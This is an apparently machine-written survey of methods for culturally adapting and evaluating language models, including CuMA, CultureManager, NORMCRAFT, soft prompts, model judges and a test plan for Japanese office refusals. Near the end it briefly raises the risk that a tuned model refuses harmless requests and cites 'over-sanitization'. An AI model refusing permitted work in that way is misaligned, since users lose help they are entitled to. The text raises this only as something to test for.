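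Describing a custom helps people who want to know what to expect. CARE's reference answer on whether Chinese people like stinky tofu is that some do and many don't. An answer about dowry could likewise explain that families disagree about it and that Indian law has banned it since 1961. But a description doesn't help someone who needs a finished letter, and users would soon tire of a model that added a disclaimer whenever it mentioned a custom.

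Declining is easiest to defend when the harm would fall on someone who hasn't agreed to it, especially a child. But a model trained to decline in such cases may learn to avoid the whole subject. The local questions in Banerjee and colleagues' data include whether certain groups in Bengali communities ever use dowry for financial gain and status. A journalist or a worried bride could reasonably ask that. If the model were trained to treat the question as an insult to Bengalis, it would protect the custom's reputation rather than the people the custom harms.

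No single rule fits all these requests, so the training data should include different requests about related norms. These examples are invented:

| Request | Who bears the cost | Better response |
|---|---|---|
| A bride wants a speech promising to defer to her husband's parents | The bride, by her own choice | Write the speech |
| A brother asks whether his family has to pay a dowry | The bride and her family | Describe the custom, the disagreement about it and the law |
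| A father wants help persuading his 15-year-old daughter to marry | A child who has not agreed | Decline and explain why |
| The daughter asks how to refuse | The daughter, if nobody helps | Help her, and suggest people she can safely contact |

People from the community should judge such pairs, and the panel must include those who would suffer the consequences. If twelve parents and three teenagers voted on the father's request, the majority label could reflect only the parents' views.

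## Serving many cultures with one model

A model that writes condolence notes for two towns with different customs has to work out which customs apply, because users seldom say. *Location Not Found* (Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models on 2,156 questions in 12 languages. The answers, such as laws and dates, depended on the country, but the questions didn't name one. The models leaned towards American answers even in languages other than English, and instruction-tuned models did so more than their base versions.

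### Conflicting expectations in one set of weights

*CuMA* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that a single set of weights can't hold conflicting expectations. It says each group's data pulls the weights in a different direction, so the model learns bland, averaged answers that suit nobody, which it calls mean collapse. The paper's proof assumes that the model's outputs cluster around a single point. Language models don't have this limit, so one model could in principle serve several groups if the prompt named the group. In practice, the evidence is mixed. Training Bielik on American groups made its answers for Chinese groups worse, but joint training sometimes beat separate training.

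CuMA has eight adapters and a router, a small component that picks two of them based on the text and a description of the user, such as "a 55-year-old Buddhist resident of Thailand". With Qwen3-8B, it predicted people's survey answers correctly 50.6 per cent of the time, compared with 45.5 for training all the weights and 34.9 for a prompt that described the person. Removing the user's profile from the router lowered accuracy to 47.1 per cent. Most of the lead over ordinary fine-tuning therefore depended on the profile, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that real profiles may be missing or wrong.

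### An adapter for each culture

CultureManager, which Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe in *Mind the Gap in Cultural Alignment*, doesn't need a profile. It works like this:

1. GPT-4o reads unlabelled examples of a task, such as detecting hate speech, and writes web searches about the task and about the culture in general.
2. A search agent collects pages, and GPT-4o summarises them.
3. GPT-4o turns the summaries into labelled examples in the task's format, about 1,000 per culture.
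4. The researchers train one LoRA adapter per culture.
5. When a request arrives, the unadapted model names the culture that fits it best, or "Others". The system then loads that culture's adapter, or none.

The main test used Llama 3.1 8B on two tasks in each of five cultures. The table gives the average F1 score.

| | Arabic | Bengali | Chinese | Spanish | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 31.0 | 48.2 | 30.0 | 48.4 | 44.1 |
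| Prompt with anthropological guidance | 56.3 | 49.3 | 27.6 | 52.6 | 57.4 |
| CultureLLM, one model per culture | 49.7 | 46.3 | 31.8 | 53.4 | 58.5 |
| CultureLLM, one joint model | 56.6 | 49.3 | 36.4 | 50.6 | 57.9 |
| CultureManager | 57.2 | 51.5 | 49.6 | 54.7 | 61.7 |

CultureManager leads in every column, but by a large margin only in Chinese. In the other four cultures, it beats the prompt by an average of 2.4 points. It did better on difficult true-or-false questions about China, Germany, South Korea, Spain and Turkey, where it raised Qwen2.5 7B's average from 42 to 60, while the same kind of prompt lowered that average to 32.

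Removing the general searches lowered the Chinese scores. Removing the task-specific searches lowered the Spanish scores and made little difference elsewhere. Training a single adapter on everything also lowered scores, and Zhang, Zhao and colleagues conclude that separate adapters prevent interference between cultures. But each culture had its own tasks, so the single adapter had to learn ten tasks instead of two, and mixing the tasks rather than the cultures may have lowered the scores. The two CultureLLM rows also suggest this, because the joint model has the higher average there (50.2 against 47.9).

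The router chose the right culture more than 95 per cent of the time on most tasks, but was less accurate on spam. Choosing correctly was probably easy because the five cultures in the main test use five different languages, so a program that only recognised languages would also have done well.

### Ten learned vectors

A soft prompt is a short run of vectors that developers place before the user's text. A model turns every token into a vector, so it can process these even though they don't correspond to any words. Masoud, Ferianc and colleagues (2025), in *Cultural Alignment in Large Language Models Using Soft Prompt Tuning*, trained ten vectors per country and left the model's weights unchanged. For Llama 3.1 8B, that comes to about 41,000 numbers per country.

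They tried to match a country's scores on six dimensions, such as individualism, from a survey by the psychologist Geert Hofstede. The model's scores can be calculated only after it has answered the whole survey, so the usual method of adjusting weights token by token doesn't apply. The researchers used differential evolution instead. They kept seven candidate prompts, had the model answer the survey with each, mixed the prompts to make new ones, and kept a new one if it brought the model's scores closer to the country's. They repeated this up to 50 times, which took about 24 hours on one high-end processor.

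Masoud and colleagues report that learned vectors reduced the error on Hofstede's survey in 15 of 16 combinations of model and country, compared with a prompt to answer as someone from that country. (The published errors for Llama 3.1 8B are identical for China and India, so one of those rows is probably a copying mistake.) But on the World Values Survey, which they hadn't trained on, a prompt with two plain sentences about the country came closer than the learned vectors in 9 of the 16 cases.

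The text the vectors produced is more worrying. The model with the Saudi prompt answered a question about who it was by describing itself as a devout Muslim from Mecca and a descendant of the Prophet. In a separate search over settings for China, model judges gave the setting with the lowest survey error 10 out of 100 and the others between 61 and 80. Choosing by survey error alone would therefore have selected the setting with the lowest-rated text.

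### Writing the norm down first

Adapters and soft prompts change a model's answer without showing why. *NORMCRAFT* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) splits the work between two models. The norm generator reads a request and produces up to three relevant norms. The responder then receives the request, those norms and a warning that the norms may be wrong.

Only the generator needs training. The researchers took 610 statements of norms covering 124 countries and regions and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write scenes around them. In some scenes a person hasn't acted yet, in others they follow the norm, and in others they break it. The generator learns to write the same norm in all three cases, so that it doesn't present one person's behavior as the local custom. Training Qwen3.5-9B on the 1,290 examples took 37 minutes.

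The main test was SafeWorld, a set of questions that each come with a reference norm. Coverage is the percentage of answers that mention the reference norm. Faithfulness is the percentage of an answer's claims about norms that match the reference norm, averaged across answers. Qwen3.5-4B generated all the answers.

| Help for the responder | Coverage | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4 | 31.7 |
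| Norms retrieved from the training data by keyword | 50.9 | 30.8 |
| Fine-tuning the responder itself | 58.8 | 39.1 |
| Untrained 4B generator | 75.4 | 47.3 |
| Untrained 9B generator | 72.7 | 43.4 |
| Untrained 9B generator with three examples | 74.1 | 49.3 |
| NORMCRAFT (trained 9B generator) | 76.8 | 53.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 as an untrained generator | 84.3 | 49.4 |

Training the generator accounts for little of the 18-point lead in coverage over fine-tuning. An untrained model no bigger than the responder already reached 75.4. Two people also scored the answers to 50 of the questions without knowing which system had written them. The untrained generator with three examples scored slightly higher than the trained one on both measures, though the difference could easily be due to chance.

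The comparison with fine-tuning also isn't quite fair. For 407 of the 483 questions, the generator's instructions revealed that the situation involved a broken norm, information the fine-tuned responder didn't receive. All the generators received it, so the comparisons among them still hold.

On another test, of multiple-choice questions in social studies, fine-tuning cut the responder's accuracy from 94.0 to 83.5 per cent, mostly because the model stopped answering in the required format. NORMCRAFT raised accuracy from 94.0 to 97.7 per cent. On CultureBank, a set of questions based on social media posts, the fine-tuned responder was more faithful (34.9 against 28.1).

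The four designs differ mainly in where the cultural information sits.

| Design | What developers train | Stored per culture | When a request arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| CuMA | Eight adapters and a router, together | Nothing separate | The router blends two adapters, using the text and the user's profile |
| CultureManager | One adapter per culture | An adapter | The model names a culture, and the system loads its adapter |
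| Soft prompts | Ten vectors per country | Ten vectors | The system puts the country's vectors before the text |
| NORMCRAFT | One norm generator | Nothing separate | The generator writes norms, and an unchanged model uses them |

### A request for sunscreen advice

Zhang, Li and colleagues illustrate their method with a request for sunscreen advice, and the norms add a suggestion about clothing. In an invented version, a user writes, "I burn easily. What sunscreen should I take for a week in Oman?"

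In an adapter design, the router detects "Oman" and loads the Omani adapter, which shifts the probability of every token in the reply. If the adapter's training data included travel advice, the reply may suggest light, long-sleeved clothing. If the data consisted of posts labelled 1 for offensive and 0 for harmless, as in CultureManager's main test, the reply may not mention clothing, or may even be just a 0. A reader can't tell from the reply which norm the adapter applied.

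In the norm design, the generator might write, "In Oman, people usually cover their shoulders and knees in public." The responder then recommends a high-factor sunscreen and adds that a thin long-sleeved shirt would protect the skin and suit local expectations. If the norm is wrong or too sweeping, the mistake still carries over into the reply, and the generator gives no confidence estimate. But the developer can read and correct the sentence. Zhang, Li and colleagues recommend letting users contest a norm or decline advice based on it, which is much easier when the norm is written as a sentence than when it is encoded in an adapter.

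Suppose a user called Fatima asks in Arabic, "Which sunscreen should I buy?" CultureManager's router is instructed to judge by language and expressions, so it would probably load an Arabic adapter. NORMCRAFT's generator is instructed not to infer anyone's culture from a name or a language, so its answer should leave out clothing. This is right because Fatima asked only about sunscreen and may live in Lyon.

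### Wrong guesses about the user

Names and languages are unreliable clues to culture, but tempting ones because they are nearly always available. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* cites research in which models tied names to particular cultures, most strongly Korean, Indian and Russian ones. When Sahu and colleagues labelled prompts by place, they marked a greeting in Spanish as having no known location.

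Models are good at inferring a user's country from other, better clues. In *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026) wrote conversations in which a user mentions, for example, buying something from the French retailer Fnac, then shows a picture of a thermometer and asks for the temperature. A French user should get an answer in Celsius. The best model in each family named the right country about 80 per cent of the time after one clue and almost always after two, but the models used the right units much less often. Prompting them to identify the country before answering closed most of the gap for the larger models, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. This may also explain why an untrained norm generator helped so much. Units are an easy case, though, because a country has one official system of units but no comparable agreement about how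 to refuse an invitation.

Even a correct guess about a user's country can lead a model to treat the user as typical of it. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment by Stereotyping*, gave seven models the age, education and other details of 1,000 survey respondents. Five of the models matched people's answers better with these details. But in 80.8 per cent of cases, GPT-5.1's answers were closer to the centre of the group than the person's own answers were, whereas another group member's answers would be closer about half the time. They call this stereotyping. Some of it is unavoidable, since anyone who knows only a person's age and schooling will do best by guessing the usual answer for such people.

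Replacing the profile with a conversation made GPT-5.1's answers less typical of the group but no closer to the individual's own. Its figure fell to 32.4 per cent, but its correlation with people's real answers also fell, from 0.61 to between 0.54 and 0.57, which is below the 0.58 it achieved with no information at all.

One remedy is to train on examples in which someone has asked for something other than the local custom, such as a Japanese supervisor who has told the team to send short emails without apologies. *The Culture Within* (2026) includes instructions for writing such examples. The model sees the request and has to answer without treating it as evidence of the custom.

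People with more than one culture are harder to serve. CultureManager loads one adapter at a time, and its developers didn't test it on tasks that involve two cultures at once, such as translation. CuMA can blend two adapters, but a blend may also be wrong. A Turkish-German user may want Turkish forms of address in a letter to a grandmother and German ones in a letter to a landlord, without a mixture in either. In both letters, the reader's expectations matter more than the writer's background, and in the sunscreen request the destination matters more than the user's nationality. A system that sorts users by identity can therefore apply the wrong norm even when it identifies the user's culture correctly.

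### Asking the user

Some requests don't need cultural adaptation. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) uses a model to separate questions that assume a particular country from questions that people anywhere can answer. But "How do I turn down my boss's dinner invitation?" assumes no country, so it falls into the second group even though its best answer depends on the country.

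The assistant then has to ask or guess. Let r be the probability that a guess is right, g the benefit of a reply that fits over a neutral one, l the harm of a reply that fits the wrong culture, and c the cost of a question. Asking is worth g − c if the user's answer settles the matter, and guessing is worth rg − (1 − r)l. Asking is therefore better than guessing when

$$c<(1-r)(g+l)$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that r is 0.9, g is 1 and c is 0.3. A needless remark about sleeves does little harm, so l might be 0.2. The right-hand side is then 0.12, which is less than c, so the assistant should guess. A condolence note that names the dead person too soon could hurt badly, so l might be 9. The right-hand side is then 1, which is more than c, so the assistant should ask, even though its guess is as likely to be right as in the first case.

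*SpecEval* (2025) reproduces an OpenAI rule that addresses the same trade-off and adds a third option, answering and stating the assumption. Under the rule, the model should usually do this unless a mistake would do too much harm, such as sending a message meant for a spouse to an ex. A line such as "I've assumed your friend would want you to mention her father by name" takes seconds to read and lets the user correct the assumption. It also avoids asking about nationality, which some people would resent and which might not settle the matter.

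Guessing silently avoids interrupting the user, but *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) points out that the assistant then falls back on its own assumptions, which can include stereotypes. Less is known about how people react over time to a model that acts on unstated guesses about them. *Tailored to you* (2026), a long-term study of personalised models, leaves that question open because it instructed its models not to speculate about users.

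### When fine-tuning is worth its cost

An instruction in the prompt is easy to write and quick to change, so fine-tuning has to beat a good prompt as well as the model without fine-tuning, and it often doesn't. Three examples improved the norm generator as much as 1,290 did, at least according to the two human raters. For taarof, SFT barely beat worked examples in the prompt, though DPO did better.

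How much these methods help also depends on the language and the model's size. With Llama 3.3 70B, CultureManager beat the anthropological prompt by only 67.6 to 67.2 in Arabic. In Bengali it scored 50.7, against 33.0 for the untrained model and 18.2 for the prompt. Llama probably knows much less about Bengali insults than about Arabic ones, so there is less knowledge for a prompt to elicit. NORMCRAFT's benefit shrank as the responder grew, from 36 points of coverage for a 0.8-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model to 13.5 for a 27-billion-parameter one.

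Fine-tuning is easiest to justify for a small model with a known audience and a narrow task, in a language where prompting has failed. It also suits implicit norms, provided the developer has examples from people who follow them well. A service that answers millions of similar messages may save money by training once instead of sending a long prompt every time. A general assistant has none of these advantages, so its developers would do better to pay native speakers to write and check the instructions instead.

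## How to test a culturally fine-tuned model

A developer who has trained a model on one community's refusals needs to know whether its replies now suit that community. A higher score on a cultural test may not show that they do, because scores also depend on the question's format and the number of local names in the answer.

### Answers that change with the format

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, checked three assumptions behind survey-style tests:

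- Stability: a model's cultural leanings stay the same when only the form of the question changes.
- Extrapolability: a model that matches a culture on a few issues will match it on others.
- Steerability: a prompt can make a model answer consistently as a member of a given culture.

In one study, researchers tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large. To check whether the models' answers were stable, they used 180 opinion questions that people in 15 countries had also answered. They reversed the order of the answer options, or asked for an option's number instead of its text. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often moved a model's average answer by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries. The published formula for these shifts weights each format's average by its share of the answers, so when each format supplies half the answers,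 the formula gives half the real difference. If the researchers calculated the shifts that way, the true shifts were twice as large as reported.

A second experiment tested cultural preferences indirectly, through a hiring task. GPT-4o rewrote cover letters in contrasting styles, such as individualist and collectivist, and the models judged them. Khan and colleagues varied the length of the rating scale, the model's role (hiring manager, applicant or career coach), whether it compared the letters or rated each separately, and whether it had to give reasons. Of the 24 combinations of a change and a cultural dimension, 13 produced a shift that was significant at the 1 per cent level. The models were more stable on some subjects than others. For example, asking for reasons moved preferences about long-term thinking by 0.77 but preferences about hierarchy by only 0.015. Asking for reasons is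 arguably more than a change of format, because it lets the model work out its answer.

To test extrapolability, the researchers had the models answer a survey as people from 65 countries. They grouped the countries by some of Hofstede's six dimensions and compared the result with a grouping by all six. When they used only a few dimensions, the match between the two groupings was close to chance. Real national data gave the same result, so this is a weakness of narrow surveys in general.

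Steering worked badly. With a prompt based on anthropological guidance, the models' answers were on average 6.1 times as far from people's answers as different countries' answers were from each other. An automatically optimised prompt reduced this to 1.9. Some of the gap probably has little to do with culture, because averaging removes extremes and brings national averages close together, while a model picks one option each time.

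In earlier research that forced GPT-4o to choose, the model seemed to value lives in some countries more than in others. When Khan and colleagues added a "no preference" option, GPT-4o picked it in every comparison.

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, gave ten survey questions to 12 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, and calculated a noise-to-signal ratio:

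$$\text{NSR}(m,q)=\frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}}(m,q)+\sigma_{\text{prompt}}(m,q)}{\sigma_{\text{culture}}(q)}$$

σ_seed is the standard deviation of model m's answers to question q when the prompt stays the same, σ_prompt is their standard deviation across 30 wordings of the prompt, and σ_culture is the standard deviation of the models' average answers. The ratio of noise to σ_culture exceeded 1 for 49 of 117 combinations of model and question, so the noise was larger than the differences between models in those cases. A ratio above 1 can mean that a model is erratic, but it can also arise when fairly steady models all give similar answers, because σ_culture measures differences between models, not between countries.

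*GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on scenarios with two defensible options. Changing the role, topic, language or sampling temperature (the amount of randomness in word choice) could move scores by more than 20 per cent of the scale, but the models stayed in much the same order. Comparing an original model with its tuned version should therefore be more reliable than using either score alone, as long as both are tested on the same range of formats. Even then, fine-tuning can change how a model handles a format, as training on NormAd did.

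Concrete situations seem to test a model better than questionnaires do. A developer who wants to know how a model refuses invitations, for example, should give it invitations to refuse. In *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), rewording the prompt changed models' decisions in scenarios by 2.5 per cent on average, compared with 9.3 per cent for their answers to a values questionnaire. Didenko and colleagues also cite a study in which models' questionnaire answers had a median correlation of only 0.04 with what the same models wrote in concrete situations.

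### Names and wording that pass for culture

Written replies can mislead too. In *Beyond Surface Cues*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 89,253 outputs from 12 models in English, French and Chinese. The models completed sentences about 18 occupations and wrote stories and news items about them. A model then picked out "cultural markers", such as foods, festivals, places and personal names, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated each one's relevance to three settings, one for each language.

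The markers looked well grounded, scoring 2.4 to 4.8 points higher on a seven-point scale for the setting linked to their own language than for the other two. The researchers then tested how easily a classifier could tell which language a marker came from. The examples in the table are illustrative.

| Version of the marker | Example | Accuracy (chance is 33.3%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 李奶奶 | 99.1% |
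| English translation | Grandma Li | 72.1% |
| Translation with names masked | Grandma [name] | 55.8% |

Masking removed about two-thirds of the classifier's advantage over chance, but this doesn't mean that two-thirds of the cultural content was fake. The score before masking was bound to be high because anyone can recognise Chinese characters. Masking can also remove real cultural content, because the software hides the names of events and works of art as well as people. The analysis covers 4,562 markers, taken out of context from only 6.6 per cent of the stories and news items. It shows that names and wording can account for much of an apparent cultural difference, but it can't show whether the plots differed.

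The same control can work in one language and fail in another. When Feng and colleagues deleted names and openly gendered words from English stories, a classifier's score for guessing the main character's gender fell from 0.999 to 0.634 (0.5 is chance). In French it fell only from 0.998 to 0.994, because adjectives and participles still indicated the character's gender.

Stock formulas are the obvious surface cue in Japanese business email, so a test should include decoys that get the formulas right but the content wrong. For example, a reply might use perfect honorifics but accidentally accept an invitation it was meant to decline, or blame the supervisor in flawless *keigo*. A judge that gives these replies high marks is grading the formulas rather than the content.

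### Scoring the explanation

In *CURE*, Truong Vo and Sanmi Koyejo's framework for "thick" evaluation, models have to explain their judgements. The framework uses four datasets, each in two versions. In the thin version, the model only judges whether a behaviour is acceptable. In the thick version, it also writes an explanation, typically of two to four sentences, which GPT-5 scores from 0 to 1. Ten models, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4, answered 1,000 items per dataset in each version.

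| Dataset | What the items contain | What the score measures | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| NormAd | Stories about etiquette | Coverage: does the explanation include every essential part of the norm? | 0.40–0.55 |
| SpecNorm | Situations involving an ethnic, religious or regional group | Specificity: does it give the group's norm and not a national generality? | 0.39–0.58 |
| CASA | Requests involving a cultural symbol | Connotation: does it interpret the symbol correctly? | 0.54–0.79 |
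| CultureBank | Advice for a described person | Coherence: does it connect the person, the situation and the norm? | 0.30–0.81 |

The low scores for coverage and specificity reveal faults that a yes-or-no test would miss. A model can correctly say that a guest behaved badly but leave out half of the rule, or describe what "Indians" do when the question was about one community in one state.

Vo and Koyejo conclude that thin tests systematically overestimate cultural competence, but their accuracy figures don't clearly support this. When every answer category counted equally, asking for an explanation improved the judgements, raising the average F1 score from 0.67 in the thin version to 0.74 in the thick one. When every item counted equally, the thin version usually scored higher, but not on NormAd. The case for overestimation rests mainly on the weak explanations, and omitting part of a norm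 from an explanation is a different kind of failure from making a wrong judgement.

They also argue that the four scores measure independent skills. But they used each score on only one dataset, so a model's low coverage and high connotation could just mean that the NormAd items were harder. Scoring the same answers in all four ways would separate the two explanations.

The prompts in *CURE* name the country or group, so the test doesn't show whether a model can work out whose norms apply. The model's task is still to comment on behaviour rather than to write the refusal itself.

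### Testing as interpretation

Some researchers think the trouble starts with reducing culture to a score. In *Meaning Is Not A Metric* (Kommers, Antoniak and colleagues, 2025), they argue that numbers become comparable only by dropping the context that gave an act its meaning. A music service can record which song somebody played, for instance, but not whether they were working or at a party. The paper lists five difficulties for any system meant to represent meaning:

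- Meaning exists only in context.
- Several interpretations can be valid at once.
- Insiders and outside analysts both notice things that the other group misses.
- What something means is a different question from how much it means to someone.
- Meanings change.

Kommers and colleagues build on qualitative coding, a standard method in social science. A researcher writes a codebook that defines a quality in words and sets out how to score it, and trained assistants apply it to the data. The paper suggests that language models could write and apply a new codebook for each situation, while professional coders check a sample. For refusals, a code might be "keeps the relationship open", scored from 0 for a reply that ends the matter to 3 for one that offers another time and shows goodwill. The result is still a number, so the method departs less from metrics than the paper's title implies. It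 is still useful because the definition is written for the situation and a reader can dispute it.

The paper is mostly about institutions such as hospitals and social networks. Kommers, Ahnert and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Hermeneutics*, apply similar ideas to testing AI. Hermeneutics is the theory of interpretation. On their account, cultural tasks have no single right answer because meaning depends on the situation, communities interpret the same thing differently, and some ambiguity is worth keeping. They propose three principles, given here with an application to refusals:

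1. Tests should be iterative. The tester reads the first refusals, learns what to look for, and continues the exchange over several turns.
2. Tests should include people. An employee edits the draft and sends it, and the tester studies what the two produced together.
3. Tests should measure cultural context as well as output. The tester asks how and why a reply worked in a particular office.

Some evidence supports testing over several turns. Kommers and colleagues cite a study in which some social behaviour by chatbots, such as building a relationship with the user, appeared only after repeated exchanges. But their paper is a proposal, and it doesn't compare its principles with ordinary testing to see which is more useful for choosing the better model. Plurality also has limits. People can disagree about how much a refusal should apologise, but a reply that accepts an invitation the user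 wanted to decline is wrong on any interpretation.

### Whether interpretive testing costs too much

Developers can object that this kind of testing is slow and expensive, and that its results are hard to compare. A multiple-choice benchmark runs in minutes and scores every model on the same scale. Two panels, however, may read the same reply differently, and a codebook written for Osaka won't work in Lagos.

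Almost any team that can afford to fine-tune a model can also afford a panel of ordinary readers to test it. In the audit by Feng and colleagues, 39 native speakers made 624 judgements of cultural markers. The median session took 16.6 minutes and the pay was at least £15 an hour, so the judgements cost roughly £160 at that rate. Recruiting office workers with particular experience would cost more, as would ethnographic visits.

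People also don't have to read every output. Feng and colleagues recommend that people define the qualities to be judged, show where they disagree and calibrate the model judges, which then apply the resulting rules to the remaining outputs. *Meaning Is Not A Metric* proposes letting models draft the rules as well, with people checking a sample. Using model judges saves money only where they apply the rules correctly, which the developer has to verify for each community.

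Comparability is a harder problem, and I think the objection is partly right, because interpretive tests won't produce a ranking of the best models for every culture. But a developer with one tuned model only needs to compare replies to the same situations before and after training, and a panel can do this without knowing which reply is which. If the developer publishes the panel's preferences and reasons, another team can see whether its own tests measure the same thing.

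### What a model judge can grade

A model judge does well when it is given the norm, as in TaarofBench. In *The Culture Within*, two judges that received the documented norm agreed with people on about 86 to 90 per cent of responses. They were somewhat stricter than people, accepting about 49 per cent of responses while people accepted 59 per cent. In *VideoNorms* (2025), the GPT-5 judge was expected to be free of cultural bias because comparing an answer with reference evidence is an easy task.

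*JuICE* (2026) gave model judges the harder task of finding cultural and linguistic errors unaided. Native speakers from the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh marked errors in 1,050 long responses. One story described jasmine as a pleasant city smell, although many Indonesian readers associate it with funerals. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best judge, with an F1 score of 0.51, followed by GPT-5.5 (0.50) and Gemini 3 Flash (0.46).

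These scores may be a little harsh, because an error entered the answer key only if every human validator agreed that it was one, so a judge that flagged a contested error would lose marks. More worryingly, the six best judges found 38 to 69 per cent of plain cultural inaccuracies, but only 19 to 31 per cent of the places where a response left out essential context. A missing apology is this second kind of error. Giving Gemma 4 31B definitions and examples of each type of error raised its F1 score only from 0.43 to 0.44.

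A model judge's reliability also varies between communities, and disagreement among human raters doesn't fully explain the variation. In *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026), people from five African communities rated AI-generated stories. Raters agreed with one another about equally well on Luo and AmaXhosa stories, but the model judges' scores correlated with the Luo ratings at 0.82 to 0.89 and with the AmaXhosa ratings at no more than 0.33, which was not statistically significant. Model judges can also give scores that are far too high. In *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026), Gemini 2.0 Flash's average scores were about ten times as high as the human annotator's on two of four criteria.

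Giving the judge a written norm helps more than giving it a model answer. In *Culture-Aware Machine Translation in Large Language Models* (2026), adding a reference translation raised the judge's correlation with human ratings of cultural adaptation only from 0.36 to 0.39. A good translation shows one acceptable result, but the judge still has to infer what made it acceptable. For refusals, the judge should therefore receive a written expectation, such as "declines tonight, apologises, gives no private detail, offers another time", and not just a sample email. Native speakers have to write that expectation, and any mistakes in it will affect the judge's scores.

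A judge may agree with some groups of people but not others. In *Jury Duty*, Lee, Sharma and colleagues (2026) had five American and five Chinese annotators rate images of food, clothing and buildings. Each panel was internally consistent (alpha of 0.86 and 0.74), but the correlation between the panels' average ratings was −0.12. The researchers had looked for items that would divide the panels, so this figure doesn't describe images in general. But it shows why they recommend reporting a judge's agreement with each panel separately rather than averaging the two, which would represent neither panel.

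### A test plan for one community's refusals

Suppose a developer has fine-tuned a model on refusals from Japanese offices. The test plan below has eight checks, each prompted by something that went wrong or was not tested in earlier work.

| Check | What to do | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen practices | Leave whole kinds of refusal out of the training data | The taarof test used new situations, but probably the same rules as the training set |
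| Norm out of place | Include cases that call for a short or direct answer | An earlier study found that Japanese speakers became more direct with people close to them |
| Prompt-only baseline | Give the original model instructions and worked examples | On taarof, SFT handled only one more case than 12 examples in the prompt |
| Other cultures | Request refusals for Korean, German and American readers | Training Bielik on American groups made its answers for Chinese groups worse |
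| General ability and safety | Run standard tests and count unreadable answers | NormAd training left Gemma with 83 per cent invalid answers, and models trained on personal values were more prone to harm |
| Native-speaker panel | Report every group's preferences and the reasons | A majority label can hide what start-up employees want |
| Several turns | Have the supervisor ask again | TaarofBench ends after one reply |
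| Later retest | Repeat the plan after a year or a change of base model | Written norms helped large models less than small ones, so a newer model may need less help |

Every other check should include the prompt-only baseline. This means testing both the original and the tuned model with a plain request and with the best available prompt. If the tuned model beats the original only when the original gets a plain request, the developer could have skipped the training.

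If the training set covers turning down invitations and extra work, the test could add unseen practices such as declining a gift, rejecting a job applicant and refusing a client a discount. Gains in new social situations can be uneven. *Cultural Adaptation within Repeated Social Interactions* (2026) had models infer norms from repeated encounters, then tested them on new scenarios. Gemma 4 E4B improved for every culture, but Qwen3-8B did not improve for Saudi Arabia.

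Three versions of a situation are not three independent tests. Didenko and colleagues point to a correction from survey research, which gives the effective number of replies as

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+\rho(k-1)}$$

Here n is the number of replies, k is the number of versions of each situation, and ρ is how strongly the results for those versions resemble one another, from 0 to 1. With 100 situations in three versions each and ρ = 0.5, the 300 replies give as much information as 150 independent ones. If the panel prefers the tuned model's reply 60 per cent of the time, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points, which is small enough to rule out an even split. With 50 situations it would be about 11 points, which is too large to rule one out.

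The test could include cases where the norm does not apply, such as writing to a close friend, replying to a supervisor who has asked for one-line answers, or an engineer having to refuse an unsafe instruction immediately. Models apply norms too broadly even before fine-tuning. When *ScopeBench* (2026) asked 21 models about one country at a time, the worst applied country-specific norms to the wrong country in nearly a third of cases. When the countries appeared together with a "universal" option, the opposite error was more common, so this check also needs more than one format. Fine-tuning can make the problem worse. In *The "Knowledge-Behavior Gap" in Cultural Taboo Safety of Large Language Models* (2026), training Qwen3-8B only on questions with a hidden taboo lowered its accuracy from 0.756 to 0.690 because it began to overreact to sensitive words.

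Evaluations should report separate scores for other cultures, before and after training. A single ratio such as C-DIST is inadequate because two identical adapters can get a perfect score on it.

This model has learned to write refusals on a user's behalf, which might affect how it refuses users. During safety testing, the developer should also check whether it now turns down harmless requests, and whether its refusals of dangerous ones have become too indirect for the user to recognize. I know of no study of this side effect, but Kashyap and colleagues list a related failure, "over-sanitization", in which excessive refusal or vague hedging removes the cultural content from an answer.

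The panel should include people who send such emails and people who receive them, from established firms and start-ups, and from more than one age group. They should compare replies without knowing their source and say what they would change. An invented report might read: "Eight of ten employees at established firms preferred the tuned reply, but only three of ten at start-ups did. The others at start-ups found it cold." A developer can learn far more from this than from "55 per cent preferred it". Testers should also explain low agreement between raters, not just report it. In *Toward Cultural Alignment*, Xichangana raters had the lowest agreement of the five communities, partly because they found nearly all the stories inadequate and differed only over details.

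In the multi-turn test, the supervisor might reply, "Just for half an hour, then?" and later, "Is something wrong?" The model has to keep declining without repeating the same apology or inventing an illness. Some conversations should also reveal the relevant facts gradually. Miao and colleagues found that in conversations in Korean, French or Portuguese, a Qwen model gave prices in US dollars 29 per cent of the time when the language was the only clue to the user's country, and 5 per cent of the time when there were other clues.

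The retest should use the original situations and a few new ones, with some of the original panel and some new members. If the panel judges the old replies differently, that would suggest that expectations have changed, a possibility that *JuICE* raises about its own labels. Differences between the old and new replies would suggest that the model has changed. Nguyen and Ahmad warn that companies can update hosted models without announcing it, so the developer should save every first-round reply with its date and the exact model version.
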